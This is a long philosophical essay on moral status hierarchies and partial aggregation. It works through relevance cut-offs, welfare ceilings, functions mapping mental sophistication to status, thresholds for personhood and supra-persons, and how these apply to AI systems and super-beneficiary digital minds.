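Voorhoeve (2015), in *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize*, reports an online survey of 532 people, mainly philosophy students and members of a philosophy mailing list. About 64% thought that preventing enough cases of paraplegia should take priority over preventing one death, but that preventing headaches should not, however many there were. Another 31% would prevent the death in both cases, and 4% thought that a large enough number of paraplegia cases or headaches should take priority over it. People interested in the topic were probably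 overrepresented.

Voorhoeve derives the cut-off from the partiality that morality permits people to show themselves. Someone who could use their own medicine to save either themselves from paraplegia or a stranger from death may save themselves, but they may not let the stranger die to avoid a headache. On this account, a claim is relevant if its holder could permissibly put it ahead of the strongest competing claim in a one-to-one choice.

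This test is hard to apply to a mouse, which has no duties and so can't act impermissibly. We could instead ask what a morally responsible being with as much at stake as the mouse could permissibly prefer. But we would still have to decide whether that being should give a person's welfare more weight than its own.

### Closeness before and after adjusting for status

In the running example, the sophisticated being would gain 50 and each simple being would gain 1. Suppose a claim is relevant if it is at least a thousandth as strong as the strongest competing claim.

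If we test closeness before adjusting for status, the ratio is 1 to 50 and the simple beings' claims are relevant. We then multiply each simple being's gain by 0.01 and add up the results, so 5,000 simple beings balance the sophisticated one, as under the plain multiplier. If we adjust for status first, each simple being's gain is 0.01, the ratio is 1 to 5,000, and the claims are irrelevant, so no number of simple beings can outweigh the sophisticated one.

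Testing after the adjustment makes the result very sensitive to small differences in status. If each simple being had a status of 0.05, its claim would be exactly a thousandth as strong as the sophisticated being's, and 1,000 such claims would be enough to balance the stronger one, but if their status were 0.049, no number would be enough.

Priority for the worse off can also affect which claims are relevant. If the priority function is the square root and status multiplies outside it, the ratio is 1 to 1,241, which is just below the cut-off. With the logarithm, the ratio is 1 to 311, so the simple beings' claims count. Someone who accepts the cut-off therefore needs to know the shape of the priority function to decide whether those claims count.

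The test should come before the adjustment for status if it is meant to compare only how much each being has at stake, and after it if it is meant to compare the full strength of the reasons to help. McMahan's *Suffering and Moral Status* distinguishes two reasons to relieve suffering, one that comes from its intrinsic badness and another that comes from the sufferer's status. McMahan considers treating status as a multiplier, but suspects that the two reasons add together and that the second grows as the suffering gets worse.

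Comparing the full strength of the reasons may seem more natural, since the test is meant to find out which claims are strong enough. But it is harsh on beings of very low status. If a being's status is below 0.001, its agony can never be relevant to equally bad agony in a person, so relieving the person would take priority over relieving any number of such beings.

McMahan imagines that he and an animal are both suffering as badly as he did from kidney stones, and that a stranger tosses a coin to decide which of them to help. He doubts that he could complain in good faith that the stranger should have helped him because of his higher status. He is ultimately inclined to think that an animal's suffering matters less than a person's, but finds it hard to believe that it matters much less. Anyone who shares these reactions has reason to test closeness before adjusting for status, at least for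 suffering.

### A species with far more welfare than ours

A cut-off can exclude animals with very little welfare even before any adjustment for status. *The Moral Importance of Low-Welfare Species* (Lohmar 2025) considers species whose welfare ranges are at least several orders of magnitude smaller than ours. If relevance depends only on the absolute size of benefits, even saving such an animal's life might be too small a benefit to count against saving a person's.

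Lohmar argues against this with an imaginary species whose welfare range is vastly larger than ours. Suppose we could either give one of its members a benefit a million times larger than the largest possible human benefit, or give a billion humans that largest human benefit. Helping the humans would do a thousand times as much good in total. But each human's benefit is tiny next to the other being's, so a rule that compares absolute sizes would give no weight to any of the human benefits.

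Lohmar finds it suspiciously convenient to reply that the largest human benefits pass some fixed threshold above which every benefit is relevant, while an insect's benefits don't. Members of the imaginary species would presumably set the threshold above anything a human could gain.

He also gives two more direct arguments for counting the greatest benefits to low-welfare animals:

- *Fairness.* Donors can almost always use their money to save human lives, so a rule that always put those lives first would mean never helping such animals, however effectively donors could do so. Even a minute spent freeing a trapped bee might be wrong, because many such minutes add up to enough time to help a person. Lohmar compares this to saving one healthy person over any number of disabled people who would have less welfare.
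- *Empathy.* An animal's life may contain little welfare by our standards, but it is all the animal has.

A hierarchy theorist can resist the comparison with disability, because disabled and healthy people have the same status and, on the hierarchical view, animals and people don't. The argument from empathy also covers a lot of beings, because even if the greatest joy a being could ever feel was a barely noticeable flicker of pleasure, that flicker would still be the best thing in its life. Lohmar himself says neither argument is decisive.

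His alternative is to compare benefits relative to each being's welfare range. Suppose simple beings' welfare can range from 0 to 5 and the sophisticated being's from 0 to 200. A simple being that gains 1 gains 20% of its range, and the sophisticated being gains 25% if it goes from 50 to 100. Their claims are close in strength, even though the sophisticated being's gain is fifty times larger.

Relative size can't be the only test, however. If relieving a person's headache and saving a bee's life are benefits of the same absolute size, the first is still trivial relative to the welfare a human can have, while the second is most of what a bee can have. A purely relative test would therefore favour saving one bee over relieving everyone's headaches. Lohmar proposes instead that a benefit is relevant if either its absolute or its relative size is close enough to that of the competing benefit.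 Relieving enough headaches can then outweigh saving a bee's life but not a human's, and saving enough bees can outweigh saving a human.

The proposal also helps with a case in *Partial Aggregation's Utility Monster*, a forum post about a being that has slightly blurry vision for a few minutes every morning. If the being lives for a trillion years, curing its eyes might be a larger benefit than sparing someone days of torture. If it lives for 100 trillion years and the cut-off is 1 in 100, its blurry vision would outweigh the torture of any number of people. On Lohmar's test, the torture victims' claims could still be relevant, because days of torture are much larger relative to a human life than to the being's.

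But Lohmar's proposal won't satisfy everyone who wants partial aggregation to protect people from being outnumbered. It excludes insects' minor benefits when human lives are at stake but always counts their greatest benefits, so enough insects' lives would outweigh a person's.

It is also unclear what a benefit should be measured relative to. Lohmar prefers the individual's own welfare range to the species' range, because some chronic diseases permanently limit what a person can gain. Another option is the individual's actual welfare. Preventing headaches might then count against saving someone's life if the people with headaches were badly off, even if their capacity for welfare was normal.

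### Three options and mixed groups

Lohmar's proposal also creates a cycle. Suppose enough bees' lives outweigh one human life, and enough headaches outweigh those bees' lives. Under the proposal, the human life still outweighs those headaches.

If an agent can save the person, save the bees, or relieve the headaches, but can do only one of these, the human life at stake makes the headaches irrelevant, so the agent should save the bees. If the agent cannot save the person, they should relieve the headaches instead. The choice between the bees and the headaches therefore depends on whether the agent could save the person, even though the agent would not save the person in either case.

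Voorhoeve accepts similar results for human claims and argues that ordinary morality already contains them. For example, if you have a spare room, you may leave it empty, although offering it to an asylum seeker would be admirable. If an old friend whom you once promised a place to stay then asks for the room, you may no longer leave it empty, but you may still give it to the asylum seeker. Your friend's request changes what you may do even if you don't grant it.

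This reply is reasonable if partial aggregation is about whom to help, but less convincing if partial aggregation is about which outcomes are better. Tomlin thinks that denying that "better than" is transitive would be a significant drawback, but that denying that "ought to be chosen over" is transitive would be a much smaller one. Combining rules in the sense used here rank outcomes, so they face the more serious version of the problem.

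Tomlin raises another problem for choices between mixed groups, which are common in practice. We can adapt it to animals. Suppose a shrimp's claim is relevant to a dog's and a dog's is relevant to a person's, but a shrimp's isn't relevant to a person's. One option helps a person and the other helps ten dogs, just enough to outweigh the person. Now suppose each option also helps the same number of shrimp.

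- If we compare each claim with the strongest claim on the *other side*, the shrimp grouped with the person count, because they compete with dogs. The shrimp grouped with the dogs don't count, because they compete with a person. Adding enough shrimp to both sides would therefore reverse the choice.
- If we compare each claim with the strongest claim on *either side*, neither group of shrimp counts. But suppose a million shrimp alone would outweigh the ten dogs. If we add a person to the shrimp's side, the shrimp's claims become irrelevant and the dogs win. Helping an additional being has made the option worse.

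Neither interpretation is attractive. Mann, in *The relevance view*, defends partial aggregation against Tomlin's criticisms, but anyone who applies partial aggregation to a farming policy that affects people and several kinds of animal will need to choose one of them.

### A ceiling on the total

A ceiling avoids having to classify claims as relevant or irrelevant. It counts every simple being's gain, but each further gain adds less to the total. If *x* is the simple beings' total status-adjusted gain and *B* is the ceiling, one such rule sets the value of their gains at:

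*B*(1 − *e*^(−*x*/*B*))

When *x* is small, the value is almost equal to *x*, so the first simple being's gain is worth about 0.01. As *x* grows, the value approaches *B* but never reaches it.

If *B* is 60, the simple beings' gains balance the sophisticated being's gain of 50 when 60(1 − *e*^(−*x*/60)) = 50. Then *e*^(−*x*/60) = 1/6, so *x* is 60 × ln 6, or about 107.5. Each simple being adds 0.01 to *x*, so the break-even number is about 10,751. If *B* is 40, the simple beings' gains can never be worth 50, so there is no break-even number.

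| Ceiling *B* | Break-even number |
|---|---|
| No ceiling | 5,000 |
| 1,000 | 5,129 |
| 100 | 6,931 |
| 60 | 10,751 |
| 51 | 20,052 |
| 50 or less | None |

Unlike a lexical rule, the ceiling still allows simple beings to outweigh small gains to the sophisticated being. With *B* = 40, about 101 simple beings would balance a gain of 1 unit.

It also differs from a limit on how much *each being* can contribute. *Partial Aggregation for Prioritarians* (Nojoumian 2024) defends such limits, which prevent one being's enormous benefit from outweighing a serious harm to someone worse off. The function 1 − *e*^(−*w*/100), used earlier for negative welfare, is an example, since no being can contribute more than 1. But many small contributions can still add up to any amount. Nojoumian concludes that prioritarians must accept either that tiny benefits to enough beings can outweigh a great harm to someone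 worse off, or that a tiny benefit to the worse off can outweigh enormous benefits to everyone else.

His definition of prioritarianism includes Separability, which a ceiling on the group's total gives up.

The ceiling also has to apply only to low-status beings. If it applied to everyone's combined welfare, a larger total would still be better, so the break-even number would remain 5,000. A theorist therefore has to draw a line between the beings whose gains fall under the ceiling and those whose gains don't. This brings back the problem of two almost identical minds on opposite sides of a line.

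### Beings the choice does not affect

Suppose some simple beings on a distant island will each gain one unit whatever the agent does. If their gains count towards the ceiling, they leave less room for the gains of the simple beings the agent can help. With *B* = 60, the break-even number changes as follows:

| Simple beings on the island | Break-even number |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10,751 |
| 500 | 14,171 |
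| 1,000 | 24,989 |
| 1,100 | None |

The agent therefore can't decide whether to help 20,000 simple beings nearby without finding out how many live on the island. This seems wrong, because nothing the agent does will affect the island.

With 100,000 simple beings on the island, so little room would remain below the ceiling that a gain of 0.000004 units to the sophisticated being would outweigh the gains of any number of simple beings nearby. The ceiling would then work almost like lexical priority. The real world may be like this if the ceiling covers all simple animals, since *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* puts the number of insects and other animals alive at any time in the quintillions.

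If a defender counts only the gains at stake in the present choice, the result depends on how we divide up choices. Suppose *B* is 40 and an agent can give either 50 units to the sophisticated being or one unit to each of 20,000 simple beings. The simple beings' gains are worth 39.7, so the agent should help the sophisticated being. Now suppose the agent instead faces 50 smaller choices, each between giving one unit to the sophisticated being and one unit to each member of a different group of 400 simple beings. Each group's gains are worth 3.8, so the agent should help the simple beings every time.

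*No Easy Eutopia* discusses a similar pair of options for views on which the value of the future has an upper limit. The limit could apply to the value of the whole universe, but then distant alien civilisations become relevant to our choices. If it instead applies only to the difference humanity makes, the view violates stochastic dominance, which is roughly the principle that an option is better if it gives a better chance of reaching every level of goodness.

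### Losses under a ceiling

The formula can't be used unchanged for losses. If 40,000 simple beings each lost one unit, their total status-adjusted loss would be 400. With *B* = 40, the formula would give this loss a value of about −881,000, because each further loss counts for more than the one before.

Putting a floor under losses would be worse. Once enough simple beings were suffering, torturing a trillion more would barely lower the value of the outcome, and a person's slight amusement could outweigh that torture. *No Easy Eutopia* rejects floors for a similar reason. It therefore seems better to put a ceiling on gains but count losses in full.

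A defender of this asymmetric rule must then decide whether to subtract losses before or after applying the ceiling. Suppose a policy gives a million simple beings one unit each and takes one unit from each of 5,000 others. The status-adjusted gains are 10,000 and the losses are 50. If we apply the ceiling of 40 to the gains first, the policy is worth 40 − 50 = −10, so it makes things worse even though 200 beings gain for every one that loses. If we subtract the losses first, the net gain is 9,950 and the policy is worth almost 40. But further losses then hardly matter, since the policy would still be worth almost 40 if another 500,000 simple beings lost a unit each.

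## How fast status rises with mental sophistication

In the running example, we assumed without explanation that each simple being has a status of 0.01. Hierarchy theorists base status on mental abilities, so to assign a multiplier to a new kind of being, they need a function *s*(*c*) that turns its mental sophistication, *c*, into a status. We can set *c* = 1 for an ordinary adult human, whose status is already 1.

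The table applies five possible functions to a being with a hundredth of a person's sophistication, a person 10% more sophisticated than average, and a being 1,000 times as sophisticated as a person.

| Shape | Formula | *c* = 0.01 | *c* = 1.1 | *c* = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | *c* | 0.01 | 1.10 | 1,000 |
| Square root | √*c* | 0.1 | 1.05 | 32 |
| Logarithmic | 1 + log₁₀ *c* | −1 | 1.04 | 4 |
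| Stepped | One value per band | Its band's value | 1 | The next step's value |
| Capped at the human level | *c* up to 1, then 1 | 0.01 | 1 | 1 |

The last column also gives an exchange rate. If the highly sophisticated being and each person in a group would gain the same amount of welfare, the being's gain counts as much as the combined gains of 1,000 people under the proportional function, but only four people under the logarithmic one.

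The choice of function also matters for beings below the human level. In the running example, the break-even number is 5,000 on the proportional function and 500 on the square root. The logarithmic formula fails here because it gives the simple being a status of −1, which would mean that hurting it improved the outcome. The modified formula log₁₀(1 + 9*c*) avoids this, and it equals 0 when *c* is 0 and 1 when *c* is 1. It gives the simple being a status of about 0.037, so the break-even number is about 1,340. The highly sophisticated being's status under this formula is 3.95 instead of 4.

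All these figures depend on "1,000 times as sophisticated" having a definite meaning. Suppose beings plan by looking ahead, and each move offers two options. Looking 10 moves ahead means considering 1,024 sequences, and looking 20 moves ahead means considering over a million. The being that looks 20 moves ahead is twice as good a planner if we count moves, and 1,024 times as good if we count sequences. A status proportional to the number of moves is logarithmic in the number of sequences, so two theorists could draw different curves and agree about every being's status. Anyone who defends a shape therefore also has to defend a way of measuring *c*.

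### Why more capacity might mean more status

Kagan argues in the abstract that beings with more of the features behind moral standing should count for more, unless something special prevents it. This suggests that status keeps rising. But the argument doesn't favour the proportional function over the logarithmic one, because it is consistent with any function that always rises.

One could argue that status should be proportional to whatever grounds it. If self-awareness makes a being matter, it is natural to think that twice as much self-awareness makes it matter twice as much, and that any other ratio needs explaining. But proportionality has extreme results for the most sophisticated beings. If the amount of welfare at stake also rises in proportion to *c*, one being with *c* = 1,000 would count as much as a million people.

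Someone could instead argue that each further increase in a capacity matters less. Acquiring any sense of one's own future seems to change what kind of being one is, but extending that sense from fifty years to a hundred seems less important. This would favour a square root or a logarithm. The argument resembles the prioritarian's claim about welfare but doesn't follow from it, since a prioritarian can consistently hold that status rises linearly. It is also compatible with either curve, though the two diverge quickly. At *c* = 1,000,000, the square root gives 1,000 and the logarithm gives 7.

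Judgements about animals can't settle which function is right, because the proportional and capped functions agree about every being up to the human level but differ by a factor of 1,000 in the last column of the table.

### Ordinary people and the case for steps

If status always rises with mental sophistication, some adults have higher status than others, because adults differ in memory, foresight and self-control. Kagan calls this unwelcome implication the problem of normal variation. In the table, the person who is 10% more sophisticated than average counts for 10% more on the proportional function and about 4% more on the logarithmic one, so a flatter curve reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

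Kagan mostly accepts this. He thinks the differences among people are trivial compared with the gap between a fly and a person, and that people may be justified in ignoring them. But he expects many readers to object to any real difference, however small. For them, he suggests a step function, on which status stays constant over a range of capacities and then jumps.

The explanation he offers for the steps is practical realism, the view that we should evaluate moral rules on realistic assumptions about what people can know and what can motivate them. Rule consequentialists already reason this way about harming the innocent. Harming someone occasionally has the best consequences, but people are bad at recognising such cases, so a general prohibition works better, with exceptions when a great deal is at stake. Similarly, it is easy to say that there are a hundred levels of status, but people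 would often put an animal on the wrong one. Kagan conjectures that there would be no more than about half a dozen levels, and gives an illustration:

- persons
- dolphins, whales, squid and great apes
- dogs, pigs and parrots
- rabbits, cows and squirrels
- other birds, fish and reptiles
- insects and spiders

People would normally assign an animal a status based on its species, because they can't investigate each individual's mind, but they would make exceptions in clear cases. If a golden retriever took a supervitamin and began writing poetry, it would have the status of a person. Some humans with very severe cognitive impairments might have a lower status, though Kagan thinks it is somewhat higher than it would otherwise be because they could have been persons. He adds that practical realism would also take into account that people may be unable to bring themselves to treat these humans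 as no better than animals with similar minds.

With so few levels, ordinary adults would very likely all fall in the same one and so have the same status. Kagan admits that the number of levels is partly an empirical question. If people were hopeless at drawing such distinctions, the best system might have a single level, which would be unitarianism.

Practical realism bears on the number of steps but not their height. Kagan allows that people might need to add a few levels if they ever encountered superior beings, but that leaves open whether the next level would be worth 1.1 or 1,000. Steps also bring back the problem of nearly identical minds on opposite sides of a line. If the level below persons were worth 0.5, a being that just missed personhood would count half as much as one that just reached it. This is awkward, but much less so than under a lexical rule, because three of the lower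 beings would still outweigh one of the higher.

Ouyang (2024), in *Intuition and Kagan's Hierarchicalism*, objects that practical realism makes a being's status depend on who is assessing it. Suppose an alien can reliably distinguish 100,000 levels, and gives Peter a status of 1.1 and Luka a status of 1 because Peter's mind is slightly more capable. Humans can't make such fine distinctions, so they give both a status of 1. A doctor can save only one of them, and Peter's continued life contains 1 unit of value before weighting, while Luka's contains 1.05. The doctor should save Luka by human standards but Peter by the alien's, since the alien's weighting makes Peter's life worth 1.1 and Luka's 1.05. Kagan regards the levels as the literal truth about status, not just a useful approximation, so both verdicts would be correct.

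The problem could also arise later if humans became better at assessing minds, because they would then have to recognise more levels, and normal variation would reappear. Ouyang concludes that practical realism only postpones the problem.

A rule consequentialist may find this less strange than Ouyang does, since the best rules for one community may not be the best for another. But it fits badly with Kagan's starting assumption that a being's status depends on its own features. Treating the steps as an approximation to a smooth curve could avoid the difficulty, but then ordinary people would actually differ slightly in status.

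### Personhood as a threshold

The philosopher Allen Buchanan explains human equality differently. Agar (2012), in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status*, sets out Buchanan's view that personhood is a threshold. A person is a being with the capacity for practical rationality, who can hold others accountable and answer to them. Once someone has this capacity, how well they reason makes no difference to their status. Buchanan therefore expects that improving a person's reasoning would enhance the person without raising their status.

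John Rawls's comparison of moral equality to being inside a circle answers the argument from degrees. Points inside a circle lie at different distances from the centre, but all are equally inside it. Similarly, beings can differ in how practically rational they are while all equally having enough practical rationality. This could be the special explanation that Kagan's abstract argument leaves room for, so we can't infer degrees of status simply from degrees of capacity.

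But the reply leaves open whether there is a smaller circle inside the first, whose members have a still higher status. Agar makes this point with a distinction he takes from Thomas Douglas. Beyond a *strong* threshold, no improvement in the relevant capacities raises status. Beyond a *weak* threshold, moderate improvements don't raise it, but large ones might. A language school uses weak thresholds when it sorts students into introductory, intermediate and advanced Spanish. It ignores differences in ability within the intermediate class, but a student who improves enough moves up. If all the variation among humans counts as moderate, human equality is compatible with either kind of threshold.

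Howells-Whitaker and Lazar's argument about AI systems in *Artificial Persons* (2026) also relies on a threshold. They start from Rawls's view that being a full and equal member of society requires two moral powers, the capacity for a sense of justice and the capacity for a conception of the good. They argue that neither power requires sentience, so an AI system that felt nothing could in principle have the same status as a human. They don't think current systems have these powers or that future systems will develop them spontaneously, but they think developers may soon be able to build systems that have them.

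Such a system would fit awkwardly into a rule that multiplies status by welfare. According to hedonism, a being that feels nothing has no welfare, so even with *s* = 1 its contribution would be 1 × 0 = 0. It could have welfare on a desire theory or an objective-list theory. If it has no welfare, its status would have to affect its rights and not the value of outcomes. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar tentatively favour recognising artificial persons while rethinking what persons owe one another. Artificial persons would need different things to survive than humans do and would have different reasons to cooperate, so giving them exactly the same entitlements might make little sense.

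### Could anything be above a person?

McMahan (2009), in *Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement*, imagines "supra-persons", whose psychological capacities exceed ours by more than ours exceed those of the most capable animals. He argues that the inviolability of persons doesn't rule out a higher status for such beings, because few people believe it is absolute. Most would allow someone to kill one innocent person to save a large enough number of others.

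Suppose that number is about 1,000. McMahan finds it plausible that someone could permissibly kill one person to save only 950 or 900 supra-persons, and that it might take 1,100 or even 2,000 people's lives to justify killing one supra-person. These figures give ratios between about 1.05 and 2, far smaller than the proportional function implies. But we can't treat them as status multipliers, because they concern the permissibility of killing. McMahan also stipulates that supra-persons have a greater capacity for welfare and live longer, so part of the difference may come from how much they would lose by dying.

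Buchanan doubts that anyone can describe what would put a being above persons, making it a "supra-person". McMahan suspects Buchanan is right that having more of the capacities persons already have wouldn't be enough, but thinks enhancement could produce new ones, just as self-consciousness seems to have emerged when capacities already found in animals developed and combined. Supra-persons might be able to experience another individual's mental states directly while reflecting on them from their own point of view, which could make them better moral agents than empathy makes us. Or they might have a kind of free will that people have wrongly believed sets humans apart from animals.

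Agar goes further, arguing that we shouldn't expect to be able to describe the criteria. If a higher status depends on a form of reasoning, anyone who fully understood that reasoning could do it, at least haltingly, and would already have the status. He thinks we should defer to cognitively superior beings about this, as a moderately good mathematics student defers to a much better one, and that they would probably recognise a higher status. Rocks, sentient animals and persons already occupy three levels within the range of minds we know, and the range of possible minds beyond it is vast.

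This is weak evidence. Rocks have no moral standing, so only two of the three levels are levels of status, and a unitarian would deny that those two differ. Even a longer series need not continue. Someone can go from no driving licence to a learner's permit to a full licence, but it doesn't follow that an exceptional driver could get something higher. Agar's point about description weakens Buchanan's objection, but it would also make it hard for us to get direct evidence of a higher status.

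*How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Respect Post-Persons* argues that views that base status on respect for persons not only allow for a higher threshold but commit their defenders to recognising one for radically enhanced persons.

Agar thinks creating such post-persons would be wrong. He assumes they would treat ordinary people exactly as morality requires, and worries about what morality would then permit. People experiment on rhesus monkeys to find treatments for human diseases, but would not experiment on humans in the same way. If ordinary people no longer had the highest status, post-persons might be entitled to do the same to them. Since nobody has a duty to create post-persons, Agar thinks people should avoid creating beings whose needs would take precedence over their own. In *Human enhancement and supra-personal moral status*, Douglas (2013) argues that Buchanan fails to answer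 such objections to enhancement, but outlines an alternative answer.

Whether post-persons would be bad for us doesn't affect whether they are possible. Kagan calls the possibility of superior beings humbling but not unacceptable. Shulman and Bostrom's *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2020) applies the idea to AI. It distinguishes super-patients, which have superhuman moral status, from beings that merely get more welfare out of resources, and notes that the possibility of super-patients is controversial. *Introduction to Artificial Consciousness* (2025) warns that beings with superhuman status could gain a legitimate claim to scarce resources even at humanity's expense.

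A being might have some of this status before it has superhuman abilities. Kagan thinks a baby's potential raises its status. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, suggest that the potential to become a "supermind" could raise an AI system's status even more. A system that needs only the removal of a safety limit has more of this potential than one that needs an enormous increase in computing power. Being convertible into a superintelligence isn't enough, since even a boulder might be convertible with good enough technology. If this is right, *s* depends on what a being could easily become as well as on its present *c*, and an engineer could change a system's status by making it easier or harder to upgrade.

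### A ceiling at exactly our level

The view that moral status stops rising at the human level is convenient for humans, so it needs an argument that doesn't depend on our wanting it to be true. McMahan considers the view that humans and supra-persons would share the highest status while every animal remained below, and says it seems "too congenial to be true". Ouyang argues that powerful people tend to confuse what benefits them with what is right, so an ancient Chinese emperor would have found it absurd to give most of his wealth to ordinary people. Ouyang uses this to challenge intuitions about mice, but it applies equally to the intuition that nothing could rank above us.

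The capped function in the table, on which status rises steadily from flies to people and then stops rising, is the hardest kind of ceiling to defend. If a chimpanzee's greater foresight raises its status above a squirrel's, it would be a remarkable coincidence for further foresight to stop raising status at the level humans have reached. Kagan makes a similar point about views on which status is flat only across the normal human range.

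Buchanan's threshold doesn't require this coincidence. Accountability could matter whether or not humans were capable of it. An alien or an AI system could be above the threshold, and newborns and some cognitively impaired adults could be below it. Accepting those results isn't special pleading, though repeatedly adjusting the criterion until it includes every human and no animal probably is.

It is less clear that accountability affects how much welfare counts. *When Should We Protect AI?* (2026) distinguishes two ways status could come in degrees. On a content-based view, beings with different statuses have different kinds of protection, so a requirement of consent might apply only above some threshold. On a weight-based view, they have the same kinds of protection, but these count for more or less. Accountability fits a content-based view well, since it makes sense to reason with a being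 that can respond to reasons, but not to ask a mouse for its consent. But accountability doesn't obviously explain why a person's toothache should count for more than a mouse's.

If accountability doesn't raise *s*, Buchanan's threshold doesn't support a multiplier, and a mouse's pain may count as much as an equal pain in a person. If it does raise *s*, he needs to explain why no other capacity could raise it further. Our inability to think of one is a weak explanation, since beings below the first threshold couldn't have described accountability either.

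Unitarians avoid this problem because they hold that every being with moral status has the same status. They can deny that super-patients are possible without giving humans a special place, but they must count a mouse's welfare in full. *When Should We Protect AI?* cites David Wendler, who argues that no properties enhance moral status. Someone who ranks mice below people because mice have less developed capacities can't easily deny the possibility of super-patients in the same way, and should accept that some possible being would rank above people.

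### Minds with uneven abilities

All five functions use a single number to describe how sophisticated a mind is. This may be a tolerable simplification for many animals but is much less plausible for AI systems. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) expect AI systems to be superhuman in some domains and subhuman in others. Even within one domain, a system might have superhuman insight and still make errors that few humans would make. They also deny that general intelligence is a unified capacity.

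A system might score 1,000 for planning, 1 for evaluating norms and 0.001 for emotional depth, where a person scores 1 for each. We could combine its scores by taking their average, their geometric mean (the cube root of their product) or the lowest score.

| Method | *c* | Status if proportional | Status if log₁₀(1 + 9*c*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 334 | 334 | 3.5 |
| Geometric mean | 1 | 1 | 1 |
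| Lowest score | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.004 |

The same system could be a super-patient, a person's equal or less important than an insect, depending on how its scores are combined. Here the method of combining them matters more than the shape of the curve. An average lets strength in one capacity compensate for weakness in another, while using the lowest score makes every capacity essential. The geometric mean lies between the two, but it falls to zero if any score is zero, which conflicts with Kagan's view that agency without sentience is enough for moral standing.

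A ceiling doesn't remove the ambiguity. If we average the scores and then apply a ceiling of 1, the system has the same status as a person. If we apply the ceiling to each capacity before averaging, the scores become 1, 1 and 0.001, and the system counts for about two-thirds as much as a person.

A theorist could refuse to combine the scores and say that one being has a higher status than another only if it is at least as capable in every relevant respect and more capable in some. The imagined system's status would then be neither higher than, lower than, nor equal to a person's. This seems more honest than picking an average, but it leaves the multiplier undefined for the systems that people most need to compare with themselves. A theorist could instead follow Rachels and assign a separate status to each kind of interest, so that the system's plans might count for a great deal and its emotions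 for very little.

Uneven abilities also make it harder to tell whether a system is a person. In *The Full Rights Dilemma*, Schwitzgebel (2023) thinks AI developers may soon create systems that might be persons but might also fall far short of personhood. Treating them as persons risks sacrificing real human interests for things with no interests worth the sacrifice, while refusing to do so risks wronging them terribly. If status rises in steps, such a system could belong on the top step or near the bottom, and nothing would justify placing it in between.

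Even if an AI system had the same moral status as a person, ordinary assumptions about persons might not apply to it. Schwitzgebel, in *Strange Intelligence*, imagines "fission-fusion monsters" that have rights equal to ours but can divide and merge at will. Giving such a being *s* = 1 wouldn't settle how many times to count it, since it might be one person in the morning, a thousand at noon and one again by evening.

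## Many simple AI systems or a few sophisticated ones

Robert Nozick objected to utilitarianism by imagining utility monsters, beings that gain far more from any sacrifice than others lose by it. If they existed, utilitarians would seem to have to sacrifice everyone else for their benefit. Derek Parfit found it hard to imagine a life millions of times better than the best human life, but he pointed out that a large enough population raises a similar problem even if no single life is that good.

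Shulman and Bostrom argue that AI could make both versions real. They use the term "super-beneficiary" for a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into welfare, partly because "utility monster" insults someone with great needs or a very good life. A super-beneficiary can have any moral status, so unitarians have to take it as seriously as hierarchy theorists do.

### How a digital mind could get more from less

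Shulman and Bostrom list nine routes to super-beneficiaries. Some depend on a particular theory of welfare. For example, if welfare is the satisfaction of desires, a designer could build a mind whose only desire is that there be at least fourteen stars. Four other routes are especially relevant here.

People can copy software exactly, so the number of digital minds could grow as fast as people could build hardware to run them. A developer who deleted a mind could immediately replace it with a copy of the newest version, whereas a human pregnancy takes nine months. Economic pressure could therefore lead to many short lives. If dying young is a serious loss for a being that could have lived much longer, these minds would have especially strong claims to resources that extend their lives.

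Digital minds may also need few resources, since they don't need food or housing. Shulman and Bostrom imagine an energy budget that could keep one human alive for a month or run ten digital minds for a year, which is 120 months of life in total. If every month contains the same amount of welfare, the human has the stronger claim only if a digital mind's moral status is less than 1/120 of the human's.

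Speed matters because computer chips operate millions of times faster than neurons fire. A digital mind that thought thousands of times faster than a person could live thousands of subjective years in one calendar year. A rich person gains little from another million dollars, but a digital mind could spend the money on running faster and so gain more subjective time. This benefit would go to a mind that already existed, so even people who see no value in creating happy beings would have to count it.

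Finally, digital minds might feel more intense pleasure than humans can. An animal that stays in a fire can lose all its chances to reproduce within moments, while no single meal or sexual encounter affects those chances nearly as much. Evolution may therefore have made the worst pains more intense than the best pleasures. An engineer wouldn't have to preserve this imbalance, and could perhaps create pleasures as good as torture is bad.

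A forum post, *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, raises doubts about several of these routes. Copying increases the total welfare of digital minds but doesn't make any one of them more efficient, so it doesn't produce super-beneficiaries as Shulman and Bostrom define them. Shulman and Bostrom also give little evidence that digital minds will be cheaper to sustain than people. The post tentatively suggests that the best way to compare pleasures across minds may imply that every mind's greatest pleasure is equally intense, which would rule out a wider hedonic range.

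The point about copying is correct, but it matters little for the rules that combine moral status with welfare, because a large total can outweigh a person's interests whether it comes from one being or a billion. The doubt about energy use matters more. If digital minds needed as much energy as people for the same welfare, a fixed amount of energy would no longer produce more welfare in them than in people.

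Shulman and Bostrom add that non-utilitarians would face the problem too. Suppose a government pays everyone an equal basic income and digital minds have an equal claim to it. If their numbers grew quickly, the payment could fall below what a human needs to survive. The forum post replies that equal treatment doesn't require equal payments, since many countries give disabled people extra support and few people consider this unfair. A government could likewise pay humans more because they need more. Larger payments would protect humans, but their greater need doesn't explain why the government should spend money on one human when the same money could meet the needs of many digital minds.

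### Estimates of the digital population

*Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, by Derek Shiller, projects that there could be hundreds of millions of digital minds by the early 2030s and billions by 2050. It uses two methods. The first predicts how widely people will adopt different uses of digital minds, such as virtual friends, personal secretaries and game characters. The second projects the supply of AI chips and guesses what share of them could run digital minds. Both suggest a number between millions and tens of billions. Unlikely scenarios with huge populations, such as simulations full of digital participants, strongly influence the average.

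Shiller counts systems that look like candidates for moral concern. To qualify, a system must have several of five observable traits: consistent goals, a stable personality, the ability to act in a complex environment, the ability to learn and change, and general intelligence. It doesn't have to be conscious. In some of the analysis, Shiller also weights systems by how "minded" they are, scoring each trait from 1 to 3 and squaring the total. A system with a total of 10 counts about twice as much as one with a total of 7. This scale would be a poor measure of moral status, because a system with the lowest score on every trait would still get a ninth of the maximum weight.

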